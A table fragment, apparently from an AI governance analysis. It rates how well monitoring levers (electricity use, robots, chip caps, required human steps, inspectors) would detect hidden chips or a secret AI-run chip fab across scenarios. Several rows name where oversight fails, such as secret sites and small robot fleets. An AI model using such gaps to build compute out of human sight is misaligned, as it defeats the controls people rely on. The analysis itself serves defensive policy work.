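| Materials and chemicals | Customs offices, producers | Little effect | Little effect | Could slow growth, but unlikely to reveal a small fab |
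| Electricity | Utilities, satellite analysts | Weak for small clusters of modern chips | Stronger if the salvaged chips are old | Strong for crude chips |
| Robots and actuators | Manufacturers, safety regulators | Weak, because a few robots may be enough | Weak, for the same reason | Moderate until robots can build robots |
| Limits on automation | Labour and mine inspectors | No effect | No effect | Slows the legal development of the technology |
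| Required human step | Independent inspectors | No effect at a secret site | No effect at a secret site | Works only while machines can't do the step |
| Early chip cap | Treaty inspectors | Leaves fewer hidden chips to maintain | Leaves fewer chips to collect | May delay the AI that could run a fab |
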